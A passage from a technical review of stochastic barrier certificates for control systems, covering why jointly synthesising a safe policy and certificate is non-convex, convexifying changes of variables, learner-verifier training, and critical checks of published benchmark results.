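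On the unsafe set, v_t is 1 and B is at least 1. Working back to t = 0 gives the usual bound of η + cT on the failure probability. Chen and colleagues prove this for a more general drift condition and use the same argument to derive less conservative certificates.

With an open policy, the recursion at a safe state becomes

v_t(x) = min over u of E[v_{t+1}(x⁺) | x, u].

A control barrier certificate still proves the bound, but it is harder to find because the drift condition contains a minimum over actions, which is not linear in the certificate. In the obstacle example, the lowest next value from S is 0 under both B₁ and B₂, but 0.5 under their average. In general, the minimum of an average is at least the average of the minima. The drift condition sets an upper limit on the minimum, so the average of two functions that satisfy it may violate it.

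Dynamic programming handles the choice of input easily. It computes v_{t+1} before choosing the input at step t, so it only has to compare the inputs at each state. By contrast, a search for a control barrier certificate has to find the policy and the function used to evaluate it at the same time.

### Products of unknowns

In the equations, this double search appears as a product. Let q be the probability that the policy in the obstacle example goes left. The drift condition at S is then

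qB(L) + (1 − q)B(R) − B(S) ≤ c.

If we know q, this is linear in the values of B, and if we know B, it is linear in q. If we know neither, it contains products of unknowns, so the problem is bilinear.

The running example gives similar products. For x⁺ = x + u + w, with u = −kx and B(x) = px², the expected rise of B is

p(k² − 2k)x² + 0.01p.

When k is fixed at 0.5, only p is unknown, and the expression is linear in p. If k is also unknown, the expression contains the products pk² and pk. They cause no difficulty in this example because k² − 2k is zero or negative for every k between 0 and 2, so we can choose k without knowing p.

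With two state variables, a good policy needs a certificate that suits it. Take x⁺ = x + u + w again, where x, u and w now have two components each. Apart from the noise, policy π₁ moves the state (x₁, x₂) to (4x₂, 0), and policy π₂ moves it to (0, 4x₁). Either policy brings the state to zero in two steps. Apart from the noise, the function x₁² + 16x₂² never increases under π₁, and 16x₁² + x₂² never increases under π₂. But the average of the two policies moves the state to (2x₂, 2x₁), which doubles its distance from zero at every step. The state does not stay near zero under this policy, so no certificate can show that it does.

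Products of unknowns can appear in verification too. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, replace the usual drift condition with

E[B(x⁺) | x] ≤ B(x)/α + β, with α ≥ 1.

This bound takes into account that B often falls where it is high. With it, the parabola from the first section proves a safety probability of at least 65.0% over five steps, instead of 63.0%. Over 56 steps, where the simpler bound reaches zero, it still proves 34%. Because α divides the unknown function B, searching for both at once is not a convex problem. But α is a single number, so Santoyo and colleagues can try a series of values and solve a convex problem for each one. A policy is a function of the state, with far too many possibilities to try this way.

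### Systems that are linear in the input

Schön and colleagues cite the work of Santoyo and colleagues as a special case in which synthesis is more tractable, because the input enters the equations linearly. This structure only helps to a degree, since Santoyo and colleagues call their conditions non-convex when the policy is unknown.

Having the input enter the dynamics linearly helps most in continuous time. If the state moves at the rate f(x) + g(x)u plus noise, then the expected rate of change of B is the slope of B times f(x) + g(x)u, plus a term from the noise. For a known B this is linear in u, so the input is multiplied only by the slope and never by itself. In discrete time, the condition contains B(f(x) + g(x)u + noise), so the input appears in powers up to the degree of B. This is why k² appeared in the example above, and a fourth-power certificate would have produced k⁴.

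*Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design*, a 2018 paper on finding certificates and controllers together, describes a way to remove the input from the problem. It concerns control Lyapunov functions, which prove that some policy can bring a system to rest. If the input can be arbitrarily large, then wherever any input affects such a function V, a large enough input of the right sign will make V fall. We therefore only need to check the states where no input affects V. But those states depend on V, so the sum-of-squares version of the problem is bilinear again. The paper attributes the extra difficulty to an additional quantifier, which requires that a suitable input exist at every state.

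The policy may also have to be discontinuous. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) gives an example in which the admissible pairs of state and input form two separate regions, one to the right of the parabola x = 1 + (u − 1)² and the other to the left of x = 2 − (u + 1)². At x = 1.5, the input can be between 0.29 and 1.71 or between −1.71 and −0.29, but it can't be zero. All admissible pairs are in the left-hand region when x is below 1 and in the right-hand region when x is above 2. Every state has an admissible input, but any policy that always chooses one has to jump between the regions somewhere between x = 1 and x = 2. A search among polynomials or standard neural networks, which are continuous, would fail here even with the right certificate.

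### The input in the kernel estimate

In the kernel method, the estimated average of B at the next state is w(x, u)ᵀB(X⁺). The weights now depend on the input u as well as the state x, because they come from a kernel for pairs of state and input. Schön and colleagues use the product of a kernel for states and a kernel for inputs.

Suppose that the data contain two observations of the car at S. The input −1 led to L, and the input 1 led to R. With a squared exponential kernel of amplitude 1 and an input lengthscale of 0.3, and with very little regularisation, the estimated next value from S is approximately

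e^(−(u + 1)²/0.18) · B(L) + e^(−(u − 1)²/0.18) · B(R).

The unknown values of B are multiplied by bump-shaped functions of the input u, which is also unknown. The resulting expression is linear in B for each fixed u, but as a function of u it can have many local minima, potentially one or more for each cluster of observations.

A more dangerous problem is that an optimiser free to choose the input will favour inputs far from the data, where kernel estimates shrink towards zero. In the example, u = 0 steers the car straight into the obstacle, and both bumps have a height of about 0.004 there. If B is 0.1 at both L and R, the estimated next value of B is 0.1 for passing on either side but less than 0.001 for driving into the obstacle, where the true value is at least 1. The ambiguity radius ε would prevent this mistake only if it were close to 1, which is too large for a useful bound. With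 a given policy, the optimiser can still exploit errors through its choice of B, but it can't steer the car towards them.

Schön and colleagues conclude that their linear formulation "does not generally extend to black-box control synthesis". They expect the general case to need gradient-based solvers or specialised global optimisers. The Lucid paper, by Casablanca and colleagues, is less clear. It presents the drift condition with a free action and describes the whole problem as a semi-infinite linear program, since the conditions are linear in the coefficients of B. This is correct for any given action, but the drift condition only requires that some action satisfy it at each state, and having to choose that action removes the linearity.

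### Pairs and triples

Verification uses pairs of a state and its successor, while synthesis uses triples that also contain the input. Schön and colleagues assume that both the state and the input are drawn uniformly at random.

When the policy is open, the data must cover the inputs as well as the states. For a car with three state variables and one steering input, that means covering four dimensions. In the heating example, adding a fourth dimension multiplied the required number of sampled states by about 90. The final policy uses only one input at each state, so most of the triples will be irrelevant, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

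We can also verify a given policy from triples by putting u = π(x) into the weights w(x, u), but this is less efficient than using pairs recorded under that policy. If the steering input ranges from −π to π radians and the kernel's lengthscale for it is 0.3, only about a tenth of uniformly drawn inputs lie within one lengthscale of the policy's choice. In that case, 1,000 triples provide roughly as much information about the policy as 100 pairs.

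However, the same triples can be used for any number of policies. If engineers retrain the neural network in a car, pairs recorded with the old network no longer describe the closed-loop system, but the triples remain valid. Engineers can also choose the policy after looking at the triples without lowering the confidence, because the ambiguity set covers all states and inputs at once. As before, this depends on a valid ε.

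Triples may also make the smoothness assumption easier to defend. With pairs, the kernel has to describe the closed-loop system, including any abrupt changes in the policy's output. With triples, it has to describe only how the car responds to the steering input, because the policy is a known program whose output we can compute exactly.

### Finite problems

If there are finitely many states and inputs, linear programming can find the best policy as well as verify a given one. Let v_t(x) now be an unknown number for each safe state x and step t, with v_t = 1 on the unsafe set at every step and v_T = 0 elsewhere. Maximise the sum of all these numbers subject to

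v_t(x) ≤ Σ p(y | x, u) v_{t+1}(y) for every safe state x, every input u and every step t < T,

where the sum runs over the next states y, and p(y | x, u) is the probability of reaching y. Maximising pushes each v_t(x) upwards until it meets the lowest of its limits, which is the minimum over the inputs. The solution is therefore the exact failure probability under the best policy, and the input with the lowest limit at each state and step gives that policy.

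For a fixed policy, the same program has one constraint for each state and step instead of one for each state, input and step. With 8,000 states, ten inputs and five steps, verification has 40,000 constraints and synthesis has 400,000, so synthesis is a larger problem of the same kind.

This doesn't contradict the obstacle example. The constraints only require v to be a lower bound on the failure probability, and averaging preserves lower bounds. The optimum is also an upper bound, but only because every state has its own unknown, which lets v reach the exact value. If we describe v with a few polynomials or waves, it may be below the exact value at some states. It would then underestimate the failure probability, so it can't prove safety.

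Linear programming therefore solves the synthesis problem when there are few enough states to give each one its own unknown. Barrier certificates are meant for problems with too many states to do this.

### Changing the unknowns

Sometimes a change of variables removes the products. Take a linear closed-loop system x⁺ = Mx, where the choice of policy determines the matrix M, and a quadratic certificate B(x) = xᵀPx. B never increases if P − MᵀPM has no negative eigenvalues. This condition multiplies P by M twice. Now let Q be the inverse of P, and let N = MQ. The condition is equivalent to the requirement that the block matrix

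| | |
|---|---|
| Q | N |
| Nᵀ | Q |

has no negative eigenvalues. The blocks are linear in Q and N, so the search is convex. Afterwards, M = NQ⁻¹ gives the closed-loop matrix and hence the policy.

We can test this on π₁ and π₂, whose average doubled the state at every step. If we instead average their values of Q and N and then calculate M, we get a policy that moves (x₁, x₂) to about (0.24x₂, 0.24x₁), reducing the distance from zero by more than three quarters at every step.

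*From a Single Trajectory to Safety Controller Synthesis* (Samari, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to unknown polynomial systems without noise. It assumes the form x⁺ = Aℳ(x) + Bu, where ℳ(x) is a known list of products of the state variables, and the matrices A and B are unknown (B here is not the certificate). The method uses one recorded trajectory of states and inputs. The policy's input is a weighted sum of the recorded inputs, with weights that depend on the current state. If the recorded values of ℳ(x), summed with the same weights, equal its current value, then the recorded successor states, summed with those weights, equal the next state. The next state can therefore be written without A or B, and the same change of variables makes the drift condition convex.

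The trajectory needs at least as many points as ℳ(x) has entries, which is far fewer than the millions of transitions in the scenario approach. The result doesn't need a confidence level, because there is no noise and the form of the equations is known. But the method can use only what the recording contains, so if every recorded input was zero, the only policy it can return is u = 0.

The algorithm's convex first step finds a quadratic certificate that satisfies only the drift condition. The algorithm then calculates the certificate's highest value on the initial set and its lowest value on the unsafe set, and succeeds only if the second is larger. Including the unsafe condition in the first step would generally make the problem non-convex, because xᵀPx ≥ 1 is not a convex condition on Q, the inverse of P. An exception is an unsafe set that consists of everything beyond a flat boundary,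 such as a wall, for which the condition is linear in Q.

Density functions are another change of variables. In a finite problem, let m_t(x, u) be the probability that the system is in state x at step t and the policy chooses input u. This variable replaces the product of the probability of being in x and the probability of choosing u there. The probability of each state at the next step is a sum of m_t(x, u) weighted by known transition probabilities, so all the constraints are linear. Dividing m_t(x, u) by its sum over all inputs gives back the policy.

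When we average two such solutions, the resulting policy at each state follows each original policy in proportion to how often that policy visits the state. For a continuous system, m becomes a density over the states. If the system runs in continuous time and is linear in the input, the input appears only multiplied by this density, so we can solve for the product as a new unknown and then divide by the density to recover the policy. However, the density is hard to represent accurately with finitely many unknowns, and the division gives no policy where the density is zero.

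### Bounds on every policy

Any numbers v_t(x) that satisfy the constraints of the finite linear program are lower bounds on the failure probability under every policy. This remains true for continuous systems and for functions with few unknowns, so we can also use convexity to prove that no policy can exceed a certain level of safety.

Suppose a gust of wind has at least a 1% chance of pushing a vehicle into the unsafe set at every step, whatever the driver does. Set v_t(x) = 1 − 0.99^(T−t) at every safe state. From a safe state, the next value is 1 with probability at least 0.01, and otherwise 1 − 0.99^(T−t−1). The average is therefore at least v_t(x), so the constraint holds for every input. Over five steps, no policy can keep the vehicle safe with a probability above 95.1%.

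If no policy can have a safety probability above 95.1%, a designer who needs 97% has no reason to keep searching. A designer who already has a policy certified at 90% knows that no other policy can exceed that figure by more than 5.1 percentage points. Such a bound also helps interpret a failed search for a certificate.

Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2014) apply this idea to a related task in *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes*, where the system must reach a target and stay safe until then. They prove that any function satisfying the corresponding inequality for all states and inputs is an upper bound on the highest achievable probability of success. To compute such a function, they build it from Gaussian bumps and impose the inequality at randomly sampled pairs of state and input. The inequality may therefore fail at some unsampled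 pairs, and the guarantee that it holds is only probabilistic.

The later paper *Upper bounds for the reach-avoid probability via robust optimization* (2015) avoids the sampling by using matrix conditions which ensure that one sum of Gaussian bumps stays above another everywhere. The resulting semidefinite program produces deterministic bounds and can handle much higher dimensions, but it places stronger restrictions on the system's transition probabilities. Both methods also suggest a policy, which chooses the input with the highest estimated value at each state. The upper bound does not prove that this policy performs well, so the policy still has to be verified.

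The kernel method could in principle supply such bounds from data, because the margin εB̄κ limits how far the true average can lie below the estimate as well as above it. Since the inequality must hold for every input, the program stays linear in the unknown coefficients, and the lattice must cover the inputs as well as the states.

The table compares the possible conditions on how much a function may rise in one step.

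| Condition at every safe state | What it helps to prove | Convex? |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by at most c under π(x) | The policy π is safe enough | Yes |
| Rises by at most c under some input | Some policy is safe enough | Generally not |
| Rises by at most c under every input | Every policy is safe enough | Yes |
| Does not fall under any input | No policy is safer than a given level | Yes |

The third condition would be ideal for an untrusted controller, but few systems with a powerful input can meet it. In the running example, an unrestricted input can push the state into the unsafe set in one step.

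### Verification can be hard too

Convexity does not guarantee that a problem is easy, because a program may have a constraint for every state. Even checking that a given polynomial is never negative can be very difficult. Take n positive whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ, and consider

p(x) = (a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)² + (x₁² − 1)² + … + (xₙ² − 1)².

This is zero only if every xᵢ is 1 or −1 and the sum a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ is zero. Such a point exists exactly when we can divide the numbers into two groups with the same total. If we can't, p is at least 1/(1 + a₁ + … + aₙ)² everywhere. We can therefore find out whether such a division exists by subtracting half of that amount from p and checking whether the result is ever negative.

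Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This problem can be reduced to checking whether a polynomial of degree four is non-negative, so that check is NP-hard. A barrier certificate has to be non-negative, so checking a proposed polynomial certificate can be this hard before we consider the dynamics.

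General bilinear problems, which contain products of unknowns, are NP-hard too. The equations xᵢ = yᵢ and xᵢyᵢ = 1 force each xᵢ to be 1 or −1. Adding the equation a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ = 0 then gives the same problem of dividing the numbers a₁, …, aₙ into two groups with equal sums.

These results describe the worst case for whole families of problems, and a particular car or heating system may be much easier. They also don't show that synthesis is always harder than verification. Verification does have an important practical advantage, because the non-negativity check can be replaced with a sum-of-squares condition, which is stricter but convex. If the policy is open, the same replacement leaves products of policy and certificate in the problem.

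Checking a candidate certificate also takes more work when the policy is open. A checker can reject a certificate for a fixed policy by finding one state where the drift is too large, but for an open policy it must also show that no input makes the drift small enough at that state. This takes two calculations if the only inputs are left and right. If the input has several continuous components, it requires solving another global optimisation problem within the search over states.

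## How safe policies are synthesised, and where verification returns

Verifying every possible policy and keeping the best is impractical even for small problems. If a policy chooses one of four inputs in each of 20 regions, there are about 1.1 trillion possible policies, and verifying them all at one second each would take about 35,000 years. Practical methods must therefore find a good policy while verifying very few, and they avoid the non-convex joint problem in different ways.

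### One program for policy and certificate

Salamati and colleagues restrict the policy to polynomials of a fixed degree, so only its coefficients are unknown. Putting this polynomial into the drift condition would multiply unknowns by each other. For a system with one input, they instead require

E[B(x⁺) | x, u] − B(x) ≤ c + π(x) − u

for every state x and every permitted input u. At u = π(x), the last two terms cancel and leave the ordinary drift condition for π. The input u is now a sampled number and not an unknown, so the condition is linear in the coefficients of both B and π. With several inputs, the right side contains the sum of the differences.

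The remaining steps are the same as in the scenario approach, except that they use random pairs of state and input instead of random states. This raises the exponent in the sample count from n to n + m, where m is the number of inputs.

The example is a heater in one room. The temperature starts between 22 and 23 °C and must stay between 17.5 and 27 °C for 60 five-minute steps. The input ranges from 0 (off) to 1 (full power), and both the certificate and the policy have degree four.

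| | Verification, three rooms | Synthesis, one room |
|---|---|---|
| State variables and inputs | 3 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Steps | 3 | 60 |
| Sampled points | 6 million | 1.5 million |
| Repeats per point | 400 | 833,330 |
| Transitions in total | 2.4 billion | 1.25 trillion |
| Safety bound | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Confidence | 99% | 95% |

The synthesis example needs about 500 times as many transitions, mainly because of the large values its certificate B takes rather than the free input. Over 60 steps, a bound of 0.80 requires λ, the level of B on the unsafe set, to be at least 5 + 300c, and the solver returned λ = 4,817 and c = 16.04. With values this large, B varies a lot from one successor to the next, so the averages need many repeats.

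The condition that makes the program convex is restrictive. It must hold at u = 1, and π(x) is never above 1, so the expected rise of B under full power is at most c at every state. Always heating at full power therefore gets the same safety bound as the synthesised policy. With several inputs, the same argument applies to the constant input whose components have the largest sum. The method can succeed only if a constant policy that the user knows in advance is already safe enough, and verifying that policy directly would need no samples of other inputs.

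At u = 0, the other end of the range, the condition allows B to rise by at most c + 1, or 17.04 per step. The reported certificate would therefore prove a safety probability of at least 78.8% for every policy, including leaving the heater off. But under the printed equations, an unheated room cools towards 15 °C and passes 17.5 °C after about 26 steps, and B would have to rise by about 185 per step along the way. A check with 1.5 million samples could not have missed a violation this large, so either the printed numbers are wrong or the computation used a different condition.

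The printed policy also has a problem, because its input is about 6.3 at 22 °C and exceeds 1 at every temperature in the range. If the heater caps the input at 1, the policy always applies full power, which brings the room to about 24.3 °C. That is safe and agrees with the 10,000 simulated runs of Salamati and colleagues, none of which entered the unsafe set.

They also tried to prove a bound of 0.90 but failed with up to 3 million samples. The smallest violation K\* was already 2.09, so no certificate of this form satisfied the conditions even at the sampled points. They conclude that a higher bound needs more samples, but more samples add constraints, which cannot reduce the violation. A bound of 0.90 would need a different form of certificate or policy.

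### One recording of a polynomial system

The single-trajectory method of Samari and colleagues, described in the previous section, makes the drift condition convex without requiring it to hold for every input, but it works only for polynomial systems without noise.

One of the two examples is a jet engine with two state variables, whose equations are built from nine products of these variables, of degree up to three. From 15 recorded steps, the method found a quadratic certificate B and a cubic policy. B is at most 193,920 on the initial set and at least 303,000 on the unsafe set, and both bounds are correct for the printed function. Since B never increases as the engine runs, the engine should never reach the unsafe set, however long it runs. The other example, the chaotic Lorenz system with three state variables, also needed only 15 steps.

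These guarantees may not apply to a real machine, because the program puts no limit on the input. At x₁ = x₂ = 2, a possible starting state, the engine's policy requires an input of about 2,170. If the actuator can't deliver that, the machine will follow a different policy, for which nothing has been proved.

The proof also has a gap, because the certificate alone doesn't show that the engine stays where the drift condition holds. The condition holds only where both state variables are between −10 and 10, but the states where B is below 193,920 include values of x₂ up to about 35.

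Samari and colleagues present avoiding system identification as an advantage of their method. In the engine example this makes little difference. Each row of the equations has only ten unknown coefficients, so 15 noise-free steps also determine the unknown matrices exactly if the recorded inputs vary enough. With noise, neither calculation would be exact, and the guarantee would have to allow for the error.

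### Alternating between policy and certificate

The joint problem becomes manageable if we alternate between the certificate and the policy, fixing one while we choose the other. We start with any policy and find its best certificate, which is the verification problem. Next, we keep that certificate and choose, at each state, the input that gives the lowest expected value of B. If there are only a few inputs, this takes a few comparisons. We then verify the new policy and repeat.

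The certified bound never gets worse. The new policy chooses inputs that are at least as good, so it satisfies the drift condition with the old certificate and the old c. The old certificate is therefore still available when the next search begins. We can stop after any round and have a valid result, as long as each verification is valid.

However, the bound can stop improving long before it reaches the best possible value. Suppose a car can turn left, after which it fails with probability 10%, or right, after which it fails with probability 30%. The first policy turns right, and its best certificate proves a safety probability of 70%. B can have any value between 0.1 and 1 on the left without affecting this bound, because the policy never goes there. If the solver returns 1, turning left looks like certain failure, and the method keeps turning right.

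Minimising B at all states, rather than only at the start, would avoid this problem. B would then be 0.1 on the left, and the next policy would turn left. But if B has only a few coefficients, lowering it in one place may raise it in another.

Even with an exact certificate, the method can fail to improve an unsafe policy. Suppose a vehicle at a junction can wait, which is safe, or cross, which fails half the time. If the first policy is to cross, its best certificate without a time limit has B = 0.5 at the junction. Crossing takes B to 1 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5, and waiting leaves B at 0.5. The certificate therefore gives no basis for switching to waiting. If the method did switch, the next certificate could have B = 0 at the junction.

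The parabola in the running example causes a third kind of stall. Its largest drift is at x = 0, where every policy of the form u = −kx applies no input, so changing k can't improve the certified 63%, even though it can make the system much safer. Users can start from several policies, break ties at random or allow a more flexible certificate, but none of these guarantees finding the best policy.

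### Training two networks against a verifier

Neural networks can represent more complicated policies and certificates than low-degree polynomials can. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods that train one network as the policy and another as the certificate. These methods require known dynamics and a known noise distribution, so they are not data-driven in the sense used so far.

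Their certificate V has to be at most 1 on the initial set and at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set. Outside a specified target set, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value has to fall by some positive amount at every step. The system then has a probability of at least p of eventually reaching the target without first entering the unsafe set.

In the running example, let the target be |x| ≤ 0.2. The function V(x) = x²/0.25 is at most 1 on the initial set and at least 3.24 on the unsafe set, which gives p = 69.1%. Near x = 0, noise makes V rise on average, but the condition doesn't apply there because those states are in the target. Using V(x) = x⁴/0.0625 instead gives p = 90.5%. Neither bound covers what happens after the state reaches the target.

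The training proceeds as follows:

1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains an initial policy, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for unsafe states.
2. The learner adjusts both networks by gradient descent to reduce violations of the certificate's conditions on a coarse grid of states.
3. The verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space.
4. If a check fails, the verifier adds the states where it failed to the training set, and the learner continues from step 2.

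To cover the states between grid points, the verifier requires V to fall by more than τK at each point, where τ is the largest distance from any state to the grid and

K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

The three constants are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. For the parabola, K is 20 on the interval from −1 to 1, and the certificate falls by at least 0.08 everywhere outside the target. The distance τ must therefore be below 0.004, which requires about 250 grid points. The fourth-power certificate is steeper and falls by only 0.0096 near the target, so it needs about 16,700 points. With three state variables at the same spacing, these counts rise to about 16 million and 4.6 trillion.

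The training also penalises large Lipschitz constants because a smoother policy and certificate are easier to check, although the safety probability that can be proved may be lower. The verifier can start with a coarse grid and refine it only where a check fails.

The expected value of a neural network usually has no known formula, so the verifier divides the noise values into cells and bounds V in each. The formula printed by Chatterjee and colleagues weights each cell by its volume, which is correct for noise that is uniform over a region of volume 1. They say that bounded noise needs no further adjustment, but bounded noise with any other distribution does. For example, if the noise lies between 0 and 1 with density 2ω and the function to average is ω, the true average is 2/3, yet ten equal cells give an "upper bound" of 0.55. Weighting each cell by its probability corrects the calculation.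 So does first converting the noise to a uniform distribution, which Chatterjee and colleagues do only when the noise is unbounded.

Unlike alternation, training can make the networks worse from one round to the next, and it may never produce a pair that passes verification. But a failed round only wastes time, because the proof comes entirely from the verifier and doesn't depend on how the learner found the networks.

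The same loop can verify a given policy if we freeze the policy network and train only the certificate. If the policy turns out to be unsafe, we can unfreeze the network and use the loop to repair the policy.

### Learning a barrier during exploration

Majumdar and colleagues consider a policy that has to earn a high reward as well as stay safe, for a system whose dynamics are unknown. Their algorithm, kernel-based safe exploration, updates the policy and the barrier while the system runs:

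1. A random policy collects the first transitions, from which the algorithm computes a first barrier.
2. At each step, the policy proposes an action. If the present state is unsafe, the algorithm fits a linear model to the last 500 transitions and replaces the action with the closest one that the model predicts will bring B back to a safe level.
3. The algorithm stores the transition and updates the policy.
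4. At regular intervals, usually every 10,000 steps, it draws 500 or 2,000 stored transitions and fits a new barrier.

To fit the barrier B, the algorithm labels states as safe or unsafe and approximates the labels with a weighted sum of kernel functions. This takes only a regression, but the regression doesn't keep the drift small. The algorithm calculates c afterwards from the kernel estimate. The regression also doesn't ensure that B is non-negative, which the safety bound requires.

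Training itself is not safe, because the correction in step 2 starts only after the system has entered an unsafe state. The table gives the number of violations and the final safety bounds for the seven simulated benchmarks.

| Benchmark | State variables | Inputs | Violations during training | Training steps | Reported safety bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 1 | 4,211 | 50,000 | 0.643 |
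| Mountain car | 2 | 1 | 342 | 50,000 | 0.572 |
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 1 | 24 | 200,000 | 0.972 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 5,250 | 600,000 | 0.958 |
| Walker | 17 | 6 | 7,289 | 600,000 | 0.915 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | 105,113 | 600,000 | 0.729 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 17 | 923 | 1,000,000 | 0.872 |

For the inverted pendulum, 90% of the violations occurred in the first 7% of training, so the policy quickly learned to avoid them. For the mountain car, 90% occurred in the first 82% of training, which is little better than an even spread.

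In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, the policies performed well against four versions of standard algorithms that subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward. On the four-legged ant, the new policy earned an average reward of 5,820 with no safety cost, while the best of the other four earned 1,404 with a safety cost of 50. Training took more than twice as long. But on the mountain car, the new policy had a higher safety cost (18.2) than the two standard algorithms that earned a similar reward (12.0 and 12.8).

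The safety bounds are much less convincing than the test results. Besides the problems with ε and the formula for c described earlier, the theorem doesn't refer to the learned policy. It requires only that some action at each state satisfy the drift condition, and a policy trained for reward may choose a different one. The printed formula for c doesn't match the theorem because it takes the worst action at each state instead of the best.

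To certify the learned policy, the algorithm would have to hold it fixed and find the largest drift under the policy's actions. Without this step, the bounds in the table don't apply to the policies that Majumdar and colleagues tested.

### Choosing a policy and certifying it on the same data

A method that compares policies on data and keeps the best tends to choose one that was lucky. Suppose 100 policies each have a true safety probability of 90%, and we test each one in 20 runs. Each policy has about a 12% chance of passing all 20, so we should expect about 12 perfect records. The policy we choose will look completely safe, although it fails in one run out of ten.

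Testing the chosen policy on new data solves this problem. If 459 new runs all finish without a failure, we have 99% confidence that the policy's failure probability is below 1%. The number of policies we rejected earlier does not matter, because our choice could not depend on the new runs. But if the policy fails this test and we try another, we get a second chance to pass by luck. To keep the total probability of wrongly passing a policy below 1%, we could allow 0.5% for the first attempt, 0.25% for the second and so on, with new data each time.

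If fresh data are hard to collect, we can instead divide the total permitted error probability β equally among the M candidate policies, giving each β/M. The probability that any of the M results is wrong is then at most β, so we can choose freely among the policies. This requires fixing the list of candidates before seeing the data.

Dividing the budget often adds surprisingly few runs. Suppose we know the equations and can replay the same recorded noise for every policy. For the 1.1 trillion policies from the beginning of this section, the required number of runs without a failure rises only from 459 to about 3,220, because it depends on the logarithm of M. As M grows, computing time makes enumeration impractical long before the required number of runs does.

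It is much more expensive with Chebyshev's inequality, where 100 candidates would require 100 times as many repeats for each average.

Salamati and colleagues divide the error budget for a related choice in verification. They multiply B(x) in the drift condition by a factor κ, try M values of κ on the same data and keep the best result. Their proof correctly allows each value an error of β/M, but the printed theorem has Mβ. For M = 100 and β = 0.001, β/M is 0.00001 and Mβ is 0.1. With 13 unknowns, using β/M instead of β would take only about 30% more sampled states.

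Some guarantees don't require dividing the error budget among policies, because they cover every policy at once. The scenario program for the heater includes the policy's five coefficients among its unknowns, so its confidence allows for the choice of policy. Going from eight unknowns to 13 takes about 40% more samples, not counting any extra needed to cover the inputs. The kernel method also allows for this choice if ε is valid, as the previous section explained. The learner-verifier loop has no error budget to divide, because its verifier works from known equations and can check any number of policies.

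Kernel-based safe exploration would need a valid ε to benefit from this, and its stored transitions are not independent. A separate final check would be easier to justify. After training, we could freeze the policy, restart the system from randomly drawn states, record one step from each and run a verification method for fixed policies on these pairs. This would certify the actions the policy takes, and the data would include dangerous states the trained policy rarely visits. However, starting a real machine in those states may be unacceptable.

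## What certificates have proved, compared with simulation

Schön and colleagues tested their kernel method on two simulated systems, using 1,000 recorded transitions and a horizon of five steps for each. The method did not use either system's equations, but a simulator can, so ordinary simulation can check the certified bounds.

### A system with two state variables

The first system has no controller. Its state changes according to

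x₁⁺ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ + w₁ and x₂⁺ = x₂ + 0.1(x₁³/3 − x₁ − x₂) + w₂,

where the noise in each variable is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. The initial set and the unsafe set both consist of several regions, and they lie close to each other.

With 71 coefficients, the best certificate had η = 0.277 and c = 0.072, which gives a safety probability of at least 36.3%. With 199 coefficients, η fell to 0.263, c fell to 0.047, and the lower bound rose to 50.0%. The lengthscales of the kernel for next states also differed between the two runs, so the extra coefficients may not account for the whole improvement.

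Both bounds shrink quickly as the horizon grows. The first certificate proves less than 1% over 10 steps and nothing over 11 or more. The second proves about 3% over 15 steps and nothing over 16 or more. These are limits of the two published certificates, not of the method, because a solver given a longer horizon puts more weight on c and may find a better certificate for that horizon.

Schön and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations from the state (1, 0.5) and estimated a safety probability of 85–88%, with 90% confidence. This is about 36 percentage points above the better certificate's bound, but not all of the gap is conservatism, because the simulations start from one state while the certificate has to hold for every state in the initial set, including the most dangerous one. Over five steps, the noise alone adds up to a standard deviation of about 0.22 in each variable. Where an initial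 region lies that close to an unsafe one, the true safety probability could be well below 85%. Nobody has reported the lowest safety probability over the initial set, so it is unknown how conservative the certificate is.

### The overtaking car

In the second experiment, a neural network with two layers of 200 neurons steers the overtaking car at a fixed speed. With ε = 0, the certificate had η = 0.463 and c was practically zero, giving a bound of 53.7%. Because ε = 0, this bound applies only to the estimated system, not the car itself.

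Schön and colleagues then increased ε to allow for errors in the estimate, and the bound fell to 5.07% at ε = 0.021. As an earlier section showed, with a margin as large as 0.897 per step, the bound can be positive only if the estimator's weights are not a true average somewhere or some observed successors lie outside the domain. With the same B̄ and κ, the same restriction applies to every ε above 0.0047.

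The 5.07% therefore can't be read as the safety probability left after a generous allowance for error, and the allowance may in fact be small. If both kernels have the amplitude of 7 that the paper gives, ε = 0.021 permits an error of only about 2% of the embedding's size at any state, and a regression on 1,000 observations of three variables is unlikely to be that accurate everywhere. The experiment shows that the linear program can find a certificate for a system that contains a neural network, but it doesn't establish a safety probability for that system.

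### Lucid's benchmarks

Casablanca and colleagues ran four benchmarks with Lucid on a 16-core desktop computer. Barr3 is the two-dimensional system above, Barr2 is another two-dimensional nonlinear system with the same noise, and the linear system is the running example.

| Benchmark | Horizon | Frequencies per variable | Lattice points | Run time (min:s) | Safety bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
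| Linear | 15 | 6 | 300 | 0:01 | 93.07% |
| Barr2 | 5 | 7 | 330² | 4:38 | 63.17% |
| Barr3 | 5 | 7 | 330² | 3:20 | 51.63% |
| Overtaking car | 5 | 5 | 70³ | 93:56 | 53.66% |

The car took more than an hour and a half, although it has only one more state variable than Barr2 and Barr3 and its lattice is much coarser in each direction. ε was zero in the nonlinear benchmarks, as in the first test of the car.

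They also simulated the benchmarks from selected initial states and found safety probabilities of about 95–100%. For Barr3, the result is roughly ten percentage points higher than the estimate by Schön and colleagues. If the two papers used the same sets, the choice of starting state alone explains this difference.

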